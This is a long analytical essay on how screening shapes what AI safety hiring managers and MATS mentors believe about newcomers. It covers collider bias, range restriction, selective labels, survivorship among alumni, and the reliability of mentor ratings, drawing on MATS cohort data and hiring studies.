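Other selection rules have much weaker effects. If an organisation sets a separate minimum for each skill, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, independent skills stay independent among the people who pass. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) simulated university admissions and found a spurious negative correlation even under this rule, but in the lower half of the admitted students. Unequal weights also weaken the effect. If the three parts of MATS's composite, weighted 50, 35 and 15 percent, were independent and equally variable, and MATS took the top 5 percent on the composite alone, research skills and soft skills would correlate at only −0.25 among fellows. Nobody knows what mixture of rules had filtered the people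 whom the 2024 interviewees had met, so the −0.76 figure illustrates how large the artefact can get and is not an estimate for the field.

The interviewees may have made a good decision even if the trade-off was an artefact, because they had to hire from the filtered pool, where the people with the most vision really would have been harder to work with. But that would not show that research vision makes people stubborn. In the model, a Connector who gets in on vision alone may be no worse at compromise than the average applicant, and may seem difficult only beside colleagues who got in because they are easy to work with. Training in soft skills might still help that person, but the anticorrelation is a poor reason to think Connectors need it more than other newcomers do.

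The best way to tell an artefact from a real trade-off would be to measure both skills in everyone who applies, before turning anyone away. The correlation in this full pool would be negative if the trade-off were real, and zero or positive if it were an artefact. Following people over time would also help. If strong views about which research matters make it harder to go along with a colleague's plan, people should become less willing to compromise as their vision develops, which collider bias gives no reason to expect.

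Comparing strict employers with lenient ones is of limited use for telling whether a trade-off between skills is real. Collider bias predicts a steeper trade-off at the strict employer, but so does a real trade-off, because selecting people on their total skill exaggerates it. A better test is whether the negative correlation remains as the filter gets close to letting everyone in.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports a similar pattern for a different pair of traits. In three cohorts, fellows with higher scores on a coding test tended to get lower ratings from mentors for "mission alignment", with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Applicants who code well may care less about AI safety than other applicants do. But if MATS admitted some people for their coding and others for their commitment, the same correlations would have appeared even with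 no such difference among applicants.

### Applicants who apply everywhere

First-round readers see applications before most of the filtering, which may make their reports more representative of newcomers, but one person can send many applications.

Reports from different organisations can also seem independent when they describe the same applicants. Suppose 100 people are looking for work at 20 organisations. Twenty are strong and are soon hired, after applying to two organisations each. The other 80 are weak and apply to all 20 organisations. The strong candidates are 20 percent of the people but send only 2.4 percent of the applications (40 of 1,640). If the applications are evenly spread, each organisation gets 82, two of them from strong candidates. Hiring managers at all 20 will say that nearly everyone who applies is weak, and they will be describing the same 80 people.

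Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, made this argument on his blog, Joel on Software (2005), after noticing that almost every software company said it hired only the top 1 percent of programmers. He imagined a world of a million programmers in which the worst 199 apply for every job and never get one, while everyone else gets the first job they apply for. Each vacancy attracts those 199 and one other person, who is hired. Every employer believes it has hired someone in the top 0.5 percent, but it has only avoided the worst 199 of the million.

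Spolsky called this example contrived. He made a similar claim more literally in Joel on Software's *Finding Great Developers* (2006), writing that nearly every hiring manager in Palo Alto with 1,000 résumés had the same 970 from incompetent people. He gave no count for this figure. His evidence was that some applicants had emailed their résumés to hundreds of companies at once, with all the addresses visible, and that the good developers he knew had applied for only one or two jobs in their lives.

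The programmer Dan Luu, in *Hiring and the market for lemons*, disputed Spolsky's assumption that employers easily recognise great developers and that these developers then stay where they are. He asked why other companies don't offer them twice the money if they are so easy to recognise. In his experience, many excellent programmers spend years applying without success because they don't look the way employers expect. Also guessing from experience, he estimated that 400 of Spolsky's 1,000 résumés would come from solid developers and 20 from really good ones, and that employers all fight over the same 30 because they use the same filters. If he is right, readers at different organisations may also agree because they are making the same mistake about the same people.

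MATS has some evidence against Spolsky's claim. Its *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied to an earlier cohort and 1,633 said they had not. Streams ranked 15.2 percent of the returning applicants and 6.2 percent of the first-timers. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but nearly half of those ranked.

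Judging by the figures in the analysis, mentors' own choices contributed at least as much to this advantage as the earlier stages did. On the empirical track, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach Stage 3. Once there, they were 1.8 times as likely to get a place on some stream's list (25.9 percent against 14.6 percent). This conflicts with the analysis's conclusion that most of the advantage arose in the early stages and that the two groups differed little once they reached the streams.

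Returning applicants may do better because the people who came close the first time are the most likely to try again, because a year of further study helps, or because they know how to fill in the form. MATS could not separate these explanations because it asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they had got.

These figures don't refute the argument about repeat applicants, because they cover only repeat applications to one fellowship. MATS counted each person once, and its figures wouldn't show whether someone had also sent weak applications to 20 other organisations. Testing the argument would require application lists from several organisations, matched by person. But there is reason to expect a smaller effect in AI safety than in Spolsky's example, because AI safety fellowships turn away most of their applicants, so strong people probably have to apply many times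 too. If the 20 strong candidates each sent ten applications instead of two, they would account for 11 percent of all applications. Newcomers would still look worse than they are, since the true share of strong candidates is 20 percent, but by much less than in Spolsky's example.

### Which skills seem to matter

Screening also affects opinions about which skills make a good researcher, because a correlation weakens when we observe only a narrow range of people. This effect is called range restriction. Small points out that a study of running speed limited to students of the usual college age would find that age hardly matters, although toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than 20-year-olds.

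In the fellowship that admits the top 5 percent on a coding test, suppose that a fellow's performance is the sum of coding and taste, weighted equally. Among applicants, each skill accounts for half of the variation in performance. Among fellows, who are all excellent coders, coding accounts for only 12 percent and taste for 88 percent. A mentor who has watched dozens of fellows could honestly report that performance depends almost entirely on taste. The mentor would see that coding matters too if they took on some average coders.

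A skill can even look harmful if the screen gives it too much weight. In a simulation by Small, the performance of 100,000 students depended equally on a test score and on research experience, with a good deal of luck. A university admitted 23 percent of them by a rule that counted the test score double. Among the admitted students, scores had no significant correlation with later performance, and in the lower half the correlation was negative. Students with high scores had got in despite little research experience, and they did badly because they lacked it.

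Google may have had a similar experience with programming contests. Peter Norvig, then a senior researcher there, said in a talk that success in contests had counted against employees in a statistical model of job performance. Bartholomew Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, offered an explanation. If a basketball team picks half its players from a list of the country's highest jumpers and the other half on the advice of scouts, the best jumpers will be the worst players on the team, although jumping helps in basketball. Furrow, who had run Google's own contest, thought the company had given contests too much weight in hiring. He had got an internship there with a physics degree, no experience and a good contest result. Norvig later said that the correlation went away when Google gathered more data, so there may have been nothing to explain. Even if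 it had held, it could have come from how Google chose its employees, and would not have shown that contest skill makes people worse at the job.

MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* used Stage 3 applicants' scores to predict which applicants the streams would rank, and the machine-learning engineering score got a slightly negative weight. The analysis suggests that this score may overlap too much with the scores for software engineering and mathematics. Filtering is another possible explanation, because the composite may have given machine-learning engineering so much weight that some applicants reached Stage 3 on it alone. Neither explanation would justify telling newcomers that machine-learning engineering is a disadvantage.

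### Correcting for range restriction

The psychologist Cyril Burt was already complaining of a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago, according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*: people judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among those who passed. The usual remedy is a formula known as Thorndike's Case 2, which R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives in this form:

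R = (rS/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation between a test and later performance among the people who got in, s is the standard deviation of their test scores, and S is the standard deviation in the full pool. R estimates what the correlation would be if everyone got in. Suppose coding scores correlate at 0.15 with mentors' ratings among fellows, and the standard deviation of the scores is twice as large among applicants. Then R is 0.30/√1.0675, or about 0.29. If the program admitted only the top 5 percent by coding score, the standard deviation among applicants would be 2.7 times that among fellows, and the same correlation of 0.15 would give an R of 0.38.

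The formula assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the test score and scatters equally around that line at every score. It also assumes that the organisation selected people on this test alone, which is rarely true. *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) describes indirect restriction, in which people are selected on another variable related to the test, as the most common kind. In the paper's simulations, a newer procedure designed for indirect restriction gave more accurate results than Case 2. The same problem would arise at MATS, which chose fellows using a composite, several work tests and the judgment of individual mentors.

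Such a correction can be checked only if some people get in regardless of their score. This happened with Sweden's driving test, where some learners took the practical test whatever their result in the theory test. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, compared all of these learners with those who had passed the theory test. The correlation between the two tests was less than half as strong among those who had passed, and the results supported using Case 2 to estimate the correlation for the whole group. The evidence from simulations is also fairly good. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, corrected correlations are generally less biased than uncorrected ones, even when the assumptions fail in various ways.

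*Predictive validities* (2009) is more sceptical, arguing that corrected figures can't be trusted until someone tests the assumptions behind them. It also accuses researchers of preferring corrections that make their tests look better. It cites a report on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, that adjusted upwards for range restriction but dropped a downward adjustment on the grounds that the two did not seem compatible.

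The correction is also hard to apply in practice because it needs the spread of scores among all applicants, which few studies report, as *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out. MATS has this spread for its composite, which it calculated for everyone who applied to the summer 2026 cohort. A hiring manager who says that test results make no difference among the staff usually has no such data.

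The correction also doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which warns of "severe range restriction" in its own data, had 87 people. If the 0.15 came from a sample that size, its 95 percent interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.35. Correcting both ends for a pool with twice the spread gives −0.12 to 0.60. The best guess is higher after the correction, but the true figure could still be anything from slightly negative to very strong.

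### What people at each stage can report

People who read first-round applications can say which qualifications are rare on paper, such as publications, engineering jobs or time in government. Research taste hardly shows on a CV, so these readers will tend to report gaps in what a CV does show. To the extent that weak candidates apply more often than strong ones, their reports will probably also make newcomers look weaker than they are. Language models now do the early scoring at MATS, so there may be hardly anyone there to interview who has read a typical application.

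Mentors can report what their fellows lack, and for a skill that nobody screened for, this may be close to the truth about applicants. In the first example above, 84 percent of both fellows and applicants fell short in taste. But the mentor missed the gap in coding, where 84 percent of applicants also fell short. Mentors are therefore likely to overrate newcomers overall, especially on whatever the screen tested. They will also tend to underrate the importance of skills that all their fellows have, and to see trade-offs between skills that are unrelated in the wider applicant pool.

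Final interviewers see people who have passed several screens. Suppose an organisation keeps the top 20 percent of applicants on a coding test, then the top quarter of those on a test of taste, and that coding, taste and communication are independent. The finalists, again 5 percent of the pool, average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in coding and 1.3 in taste, but are only average in communication. The interviewer will say that newcomers can't communicate, and a mentor at the fellowship with only a coding test will say that they have no taste, even if both organisations drew on the same applicants. MATS describes the hiring it heard about at the end of 2025 as "hyper-selective", so final interviewers in this field probably underestimate how many newcomers lack the basics. They are also the most likely to believe in a trade-off between vision and collaboration, especially at organisations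 where candidates with both go elsewhere.

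## What goes unseen when rejected applicants and leavers are not followed?

A hiring manager who believes that people without publications can't do alignment research will reject every applicant who has none. The manager then sees how the published hires perform but not how the others would have done, so nothing that happens at work will contradict the belief, even if it is wrong.

Suppose an organisation hires five of its 100 applicants, and four of the five do well. The share of applicants who would have done well could be as low as 4 percent, if every rejected applicant would have failed, or as high as 99 percent, if they would all have succeeded. The hiring manager may have good reasons to think the true share is near the bottom of that range, but those reasons can't come from the organisation's own results.

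Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after a paper of that name. A label is the outcome someone wants to predict, and past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where we find out whether a defendant would fail to return to court only if the judge releases them. A court that wanted to compare its judges with an algorithm would have no outcomes for the people its judges had jailed. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision process that people are trying to improve.

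One remedy is to study similar people who were accepted. If a few organisations hire researchers without publications, others can learn from how those researchers do. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual methods assume everyone had some chance of selection. If all the experts would reject a certain kind of person, there are no outcomes to learn from. So the more widely AI safety employers share a belief about who is unsuitable, the less evidence there is to test it. This is a particular worry because these employers rely so much on each other's references.

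Managers hear about some of the applicants they rejected. In a small field, they are likely to notice one who later publishes a well-known paper, but they can easily forget one who goes back to a job in insurance. Neither outcome shows how the applicant would have performed if hired.

### When rejected people get in

Institutions occasionally have to take people they have turned down. In 1979, a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students, according to *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012). The school's staff had interviewed every applicant and had rejected these 50 largely because of the impressions they made. The interviews were unstructured, meaning that interviewers could ask different applicants different questions.

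According to Acuity Insights' *How interviews could be misleading your admissions process*, when a law raised a Houston medical school's class from 150 to 200, other schools had already taken the remaining top-ranked candidates. The school therefore had to go well down its list and admit applicants it had first rejected. In 1987, DeVaul and colleagues published a comparison of these students with the rest of the class. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in drop-out rates, academic results, clinical performance or honours.

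The study was small, though. With groups of 50 and 150, the 95 percent interval for a difference in average performance extends about a third of a standard deviation either way, so the accepted students could have been somewhat better without the study detecting it. The rejected students had also fallen short mainly in the interview, so their academic records were probably adequate. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how people without the necessary science would have done.

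Medical school also spends years bringing everyone up to a common standard, which may close gaps that existed at the start. An AI safety organisation that needs someone to lead a project in their first month has no time for such training. The Houston result therefore supports offering fellowships to people who interview badly more than it supports hiring them as research leads.

The Houston interviewers may well have felt that they had learned a lot about each applicant. To test how far such a feeling can be trusted, Dana and colleagues asked students to interview other students and predict their grades. In some interviews, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through to answering by a rule that had nothing to do with the truth. Interviewers still thought they could infer about as much about the person as when the answers were honest. They had no outcomes to check their impressions against,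 so they could not notice that anything was wrong.

An employer can also experiment by trying less familiar kinds of people to find out how they do. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) describe hiring as a balance between this exploration and exploitation, which means picking the kinds of people who have done well before. They studied 88,666 applications to a large American company between 2016 and 2019, for jobs such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their CVs, and 90 percent of the interviews did not lead to a hire.

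Li and colleagues built a standard algorithm that chose to interview the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired, and an exploring algorithm that also favored applicants whose chances were more uncertain. If two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20 percent, but the company has seen hundreds of people like one of them and hardly any like the other, the exploring algorithm picks the unfamiliar one. By their estimates, the company would hire 32 percent of the standard algorithm's picks and 27 percent of the exploring algorithm's, compared with 10 percent of the recruiters' picks. The exploring algorithm would also have raised the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4 to 24.3 percent, while the standard one would have cut it to 4.2 percent.

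The company had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose, so Li and colleagues had to infer their outcomes from similar applicants it had interviewed. This method would overrate the algorithms if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could detect such weaknesses, the strict ones should have chosen better people, yet their picks did no better than those of the lenient recruiters.

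The study's main limitation is that it defines "success" as the company making an offer and the applicant accepting it. An algorithm could do well just by learning the tastes of later interviewers. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees, and these weakly favoured the algorithms. The recruiters also judged people from an online form, and a mentor who reads a research proposal closely may do better.

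An employer can learn a lot from even a few exceptions. Suppose a manager thinks the success rate of researchers without publications is equally likely to be 10 percent or 50 percent. If one such hire succeeds, the manager's probability for the higher rate should rise from 50 to 83 percent. If the hire fails, it should drop to 36 percent. This assumes that the manager picks a typical unpublished applicant. In practice, managers make exceptions for people who are remarkable in some other way, so their success is much weaker evidence about the rest.

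### Second chances at MATS

The nearest thing to the Houston experiment in alignment was deliberate. MATS let some applicants for summer 2026 into Stage 3 by special routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports on 14 who had not advanced normally but had scored in the top tenth on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them, or 36 percent, compared with 19 percent of all Stage 3 applicants on the empirical track. Streams ranked none of the 14 applicants with the lowest composite scores among those who had advanced normally. The analysis concludes that the special route "added clear value".

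However, the coders' outcomes are poor evidence of what happens to people with low composite scores, because the coders' average composite was 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for everyone at Stage 3. The 14 lowest regular applicants averaged 0.06. It isn't clear why the coders had failed to advance. The analysis gives the cutoff as 0.00 but describes a group with an average of 2.12 as clearly below it, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

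That group was the applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. Of his 23 trainees in the pool, nine had passed Stage 2 and 14 had not. Streams ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, almost the same share, although those who passed had a higher average composite (2.87). With so few people, the true rates could be far apart. Nanda had also worked with them already, and some of the rankings may be his own. If so, they show that a mentor who knows a person's work can disagree with a score based on an application, but not which of the two was right.

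A larger group reached Stage 3 because a language model had matched them to a stream. Excluding applicants matched only to Nanda, streams ranked 13 of 118, or 11 percent. The analysis treats this as modestly encouraging because it is above the "floor" of 0 percent among the 892 applicants whom MATS rejected at Stage 2 and gave no special route. But streams ranked none of those 892 because they never reached the streams' final choice, so the zero doesn't show how many streams would have ranked. Even 5 percent would be about 45 people, nearly a third as many as the 147 whom streams did rank on this track.

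MATS could replace the zero with an estimate by sending 50 randomly chosen rejects on to Stage 3 without telling the streams which they were. If the streams ranked none of the 50, the 95 percent interval for the share of all rejects they would rank would run from 0 to about 7 percent, which would be evidence for the composite. The test would require reading 50 more applications.

A mentor's ranking is still only an opinion formed before any work begins. Now that the summer fellowship should be over, MATS could compare mentors' scores for the specially advanced fellows with their scores for the others. But the specially advanced group would have at most about 35 fellows, all of whom got in because they had been picked out as promising.

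Streams ranked some returning applicants whom MATS had presumably rejected before. Their success supports the mentors who named a missing skill if they had acquired it in the meantime, but if they hadn't changed, MATS may have been wrong the first time. The application form can't show which happened. However, MATS's analysts use an identifier for each person that seems to connect records from different cohorts, so it might be possible to compare old and new applications without asking anyone.

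Applicants who reapply are not typical of everyone who was rejected, either. American Medical News (2012) reported on a study of 3,326 people who reapplied to medical school the year after a rejection. Age, debts, test scores and other career opportunities affected who tried again. In AI safety, a good software engineer with a standing offer elsewhere may be one of the first to give up. Those who reapply could therefore be weaker than those who gave up, even if many of them were nearly accepted last time.

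*Career Decisions of Unaccepted Applicants to Medical School* surveyed a national sample of the 16,837 people who had failed to get into the class of 1971–1972. Most of the 1,933 who replied had applied again, and 27 percent had got into a school in the United States or abroad by 1973. About half of those still without a place were studying or working in health-related fields. No AI safety organisation seems to have published a similar survey, so nobody knows how many rejected newcomers eventually entered the field by another route.

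### The alumni who reply

A fellowship may not follow the career of everyone it admits. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment: 49 percent in a job or internship, and 29 percent as independent researchers.

If no nonrespondents were working on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 0.46 × 78, or about 36 percent. If all of them were, it would be about 90 percent. Both extremes are unlikely. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to be working on alignment, the share would be 57 percent, which is a good result but would leave more than 40 percent of alumni doing something else. For jobs and internships alone, the bounds are 23 and 77 percent.

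The survey did reach some discouraged people. One had been applying for AI safety positions "for years" and had begun to doubt it was worthwhile. Another said the programme had left them feeling they had no place in the field. But people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys, so there are probably more like them among those who didn't reply.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 self-selected respondents. MATS calls it "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and gives no response rate, so the same bounds can't be calculated. In every cohort listed, at least 83 percent of respondents said they worked at an AI safety organisation. Shares that high are about what one would expect if the alumni who reply are the ones with such jobs, though they would be remarkable if they held for all alumni.

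The 2025 survey also asked what had helped. Improved research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The analysis's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more than skills depends on grouping the last three answers, which total 75 mentions. To find out whether the skills were enough to get a job, MATS would need to hear from fellows who learned just as much and were not hired.

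The same gap affects what mentors conclude about skills. Suppose 50 of 100 former fellows stay in alignment, and 40 of those 50 have good research taste. A mentor who works with them may decide that people need taste to last in the field. To check this, the mentor also needs to know how many of the 50 who left had good taste, and normally that figure isn't available. If it was also 40, taste made no difference to who stayed. Perhaps the leavers ran out of savings or couldn't get a visa.

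### Mentors as survivors

Mentors stayed in the field themselves, so it is natural for them to think that what they did was necessary. A mentor whose career began with a good post on LessWrong may tell every fellow to write one. In the 2024 survey, such posts were the most common kind of alignment publication, and 45 percent of respondents had written at least one. This supports the mentor's advice only if the people who left were less likely to have written one.

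The route a mentor took into the field may also have become harder. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, 878 people applied for cohort 7.0, in the winter of 2024–25, and 2,210 for summer 2026. A mentor who got noticed in 2021 for a promising idea and a lot of enthusiasm might not pass the first screen today. That mentor still knows what the work demands, even if they can't easily explain how they do it, but is a better guide to the work than to how people get in. If a former physicist, a self-taught programmer and a philosopher all think research taste is essential, they are less likely to be generalising from one shared path.

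Someone could check mentors' predictions about individuals by following every fellow. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77 percent of the fellows they evaluated could achieve a paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41 percent could get a job offer from an AI safety team. So mentors thought at least 36 percent of these fellows could achieve such a paper but not get such an offer. The fellows most often named their publication record and funding as their biggest remaining obstacles.

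Experienced professionals who have tried to enter the field also talk a lot about obstacles other than skill. In the interview study of 18 such people, who had worked for 15 years on average, seven felt they could no longer keep investing in the move. Nine said they did not know which signals employers were looking for. Three could afford the change themselves but knew others who could not, and some who had been through transition programmes said that many fellow participants had given up. A mentor would have met few of these people and might have assumed they were absent because they lacked ability or commitment.

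Their accounts have the opposite weakness to the mentors'. Someone who has had a dozen rejections and no feedback can describe the process in detail but can only guess at the reasons, and blaming the process is more comfortable. Most of the 18 had also volunteered to be interviewed. People who found a job in a month had less reason to come forward, and those who had lost interest in AI safety probably never saw the article that prompted the others. The interviewers did not separate people who had got in from people still trying, so we can't treat seven out of 18 as a drop-out rate.

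One reader of that study, who had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, commented that several people in AI safety had said former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. Yet the governance organisations that Teichman interviewed for MATS complained that candidates lacked direct experience of government. The two complaints may not come from the same people, and some officials surely are rigid. But an organisation that rejects former officials for this reason will never employ the ones who could prove it wrong, and it may keep reporting that it can't find anyone who knows how government works.

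## When a mentor names a missing skill, is that the skill that was missing?

A mentor who blames a failed project on the fellow's poor research taste has judged both that the project went badly and that taste was the reason. The first judgment is usually easy, because after ten weeks the mentor can see whether there is a result. The second is harder, because the mentor has to rule out slow coding, a bug that nobody found, vague instructions, and a question that looked good to everyone but had a dull answer. Even a mentor who had met a representative sample of newcomers could get the reason wrong.

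### One quality or four

MATS asks mentors to score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, commitment to reducing the risks of AI). MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applies principal component analysis to these scores for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0.

With two scores, the method can be pictured as a graph on which each fellow is a point, with one score on each axis. The points form a round cloud if the scores are unrelated, and the cloud stretches along a diagonal if fellows who do well on one also do well on the other. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first component, then the longest direction at right angles to it, and so on until there are as many components as scores. The first component's share of the total variance measures how much of the difference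 between fellows a single number could capture. That share would be 100 percent for four identical scores and 25 percent for four unrelated ones, though chance would raise the latter to about 30 percent in a cohort of this size.

The first component accounted for 62, 60, 66 and 69 percent of the variance in the four cohorts, which had 95, 76, 106 and 93 fellows with complete scores. All four scores contributed to it about equally, so it is close to a plain average. MATS concludes that mentors mostly rate fellows on one scale of overall quality, and calls this a halo effect, meaning that one general impression influences the separate scores.

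That conclusion goes a little too far. MATS writes that the second component explains 10 to 15 percent of the variance and advises against reading much into it, but the table shows 21 to 23 percent in every cohort. If MATS first scaled the four scores to the same spread, as is usual, these percentages imply that the scores fall into two pairs, with correlations of about 0.66 to 0.80 within a pair and about 0.37 to 0.48 between pairs. The percentages don't show which scores go together, but the natural guess is domain skill with research execution, and AI safety knowledge with mission alignment. A coding test in cohort 8.0 weakly hints at this pairing, since it correlated at about −0.1 with each of the first two scores and −0.33 with each of the other two.

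So mentors probably do distinguish a capable researcher from someone who understands and cares about the risks of AI. There is much less evidence that they can tell whether a weak researcher lacks subject knowledge or the ability to get experiments done. None of the four scores measures research taste, so we can't use them to tell whether mentors distinguish it from anything else.

### Halo, leniency or real overlap

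Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, trace the complaint that raters can't separate a person's qualities to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who made it in 1920 about an organisation's rating system. They analysed supervisors' ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 at a mixture of banks, retailers and other firms. Differences between a manager's separate skills explained 1 to 11 percent of the variance in the ratings, compared with more than 27 percent for general performance and more than 49 percent for effects connected with the rater. The supervisors had received training and practised on mock assessments, which most alignment mentors probably haven't done.

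But fellows who are strong in one skill may in fact tend to be strong in others. A fellow who has read widely in AI safety knows which methods have already failed and wastes less time on them. A fellow who works 60 hours a week may learn and finish more. If so, mentors who give a fellow similar scores for different skills are describing that fellow correctly.

A third explanation is that some mentors are stricter than others. If one mentor gives 8s for everything and another gives 6s, the four scores will be correlated across the cohort even without a halo effect. Among the manufacturer's supervisors, these differences accounted for 17 to 22 percent of the variance. If they accounted for 20 percent at MATS and nothing else connected the scores, the first component would already account for 40 percent of the variance. For mentors with several fellows, MATS could remove this effect by subtracting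 each mentor's average from their scores, but it doesn't report having done so.

The admission process gives a small reason to doubt that the skills really overlap. Selection tends to lower the correlations between admitted people's skills (collider bias), yet mentors' scores for those skills are clearly positively correlated. Real overlap would have to be strong to remain visible after selection, whereas halo and leniency arise after admission, so selection doesn't reduce them. The argument is weak if the qualities that got fellows admitted had little to do with what mentors later scored.

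A better test needs two mentors who have both worked with each fellow and haven't compared notes. Suppose the first mentor's scores for coding and safety knowledge correlate at 0.5. If the skills really go together, the first mentor's coding scores should also predict the second mentor's knowledge scores. If the correlation came from the first mentor's general impression or generosity, it should mostly disappear when the knowledge scores come from the second mentor. The benchmark is how closely the two mentors agree about coding. If they agree on coding at 0.6, but one's coding scores correlate with the other's knowledge scores at only 0.1, the skills are distinct and mentors can judge them separately. If both figures are 0.5, one overall score would be enough.

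Two mentors can still show the same halo effect, since a fellow who speaks confidently may impress both of them. But the test would detect impressions that only one mentor has, and MATS could try it on a small scale now because some fellows had more than one evaluation. MATS averaged those evaluations before doing its analysis.

### How far two supervisors agree

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which combines 132 samples, gives the best current estimate of how closely supervisors agree about employees in general. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlated at 0.65. If ratings are normally distributed, two supervisors who each compare the same two workers will agree on which is better about 73 percent of the time, versus 50 percent by chance. A widely used estimate from 1996 was lower, with a correlation of 0.52,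 or 67 percent agreement.

Agreement also depends on the job. The correlation was 0.68 for ordinary staff and 0.57 for managers, perhaps because a manager's achievements are harder to see. Leading a research project seems closer to management in this respect, so 0.57 may be the better guess for mentors in alignment.

All these figures are about how well someone is doing. Supervisors probably agree less about why, given how little of the variance in the British ratings came from separate skills. Supervisors who disagree may both be right, though. Jackson and colleagues point out that one may see an employee with clients while another sees the same person organising deliveries. Similarly, a mentor who meets a fellow once a week to discuss ideas and an engineer who reviews the fellow's code could each correctly name a different gap.

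Asking the fellow is unlikely to settle whether the mentor is right. According to *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, people's ratings of their own work correlated with their supervisors' at only 0.22 across 115 samples and nearly 38,000 people. At that correlation, a worker and a supervisor would agree about 57 percent of the time on whether the worker was better than a colleague, provided the worker judged both by the same standard. The correlation doesn't show which of them is the better judge.

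MATS has reviewers score the research plans that fellows write during the programme, which gives it a second opinion on many of them. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated with the mentors' average scores at 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. The reviewers judged a plan while the mentors judged three months of work, and the reviewers' criteria changed in 9.0, so the correlations could be low even if both groups judged well. But we would expect research taste to show in a plan, so mentors and reviewers could give quite different answers about which fellows have it.

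### Good compared with whom?

Mentors gave fellows average scores of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. MATS describes this as remarkably stable and suggests that applicant quality limits the quality of fellows more than the selection process does. The share of fellows averaging at least 8 varied more, at 22, 33, 25 and 40 percent. The rise from cohort 8.0 to cohort 9.0 is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but it is only about a third of a point on the average score.

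Average ratings could be flat because fellows stayed about equally good, or because mentors gave about 7 to a typical fellow in the current cohort, however good that cohort was. If a mentor who grades relative to the cohort says a fellow is weak at research execution, they mean weaker than the other fellows. That fellow might still be stronger than most junior staff at the organisations that hire from MATS.

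After an earlier cohort, MATS reported how strongly mentors supported continuing each fellow's research, on a scale where 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped and 5 meant they were on the fence. A reader suspected that 7s and 8s were neutral scores, as they are in many customer surveys. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was very obviously justified. But 46 percent of the projects got a 9 or 10, so other mentors must have given those scores more readily, and an 8 from this mentor may have been higher praise than a 9 from another.

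The standard can also change when the mentors do. Kidd has written that the bar for MATS fellows rose with every programme, citing mentor ratings among other measures. The head of another organisation in the field replied that the typical fellow had obviously got worse, and that half of them could hardly explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed the claim about half, but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution and less about strategic knowledge, which he thought was a good thing. Both men could therefore be right about the same fellows, each by his own standard. The critic wanted to see the ratings broken down by mentor, which would help because a mentor who has supervised several cohorts is more likely to have applied the same standard to all of them.

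It would also help to ask mentors questions with an outside standard. For example, MATS once asked mentors whether fellows could get a job offer from a safety team. Mentors can be wrong about that, but the question means the same thing even when the rest of the cohort improves.

### Different work, different gaps

What counts as a missing skill also depends on the research area. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fits a separate model for each area, using five application scores to predict which applicants the streams would rank for summer 2026. The three main areas are interpretability, capability evaluations (testing whether AI systems can do dangerous things) and control (finding ways to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to). The table shows the factor by which an applicant's odds of being ranked are multiplied when they score one standard deviation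 higher on one skill and the same on the other four.

| Research area | Mathematics | Software engineering | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Control and oversight | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

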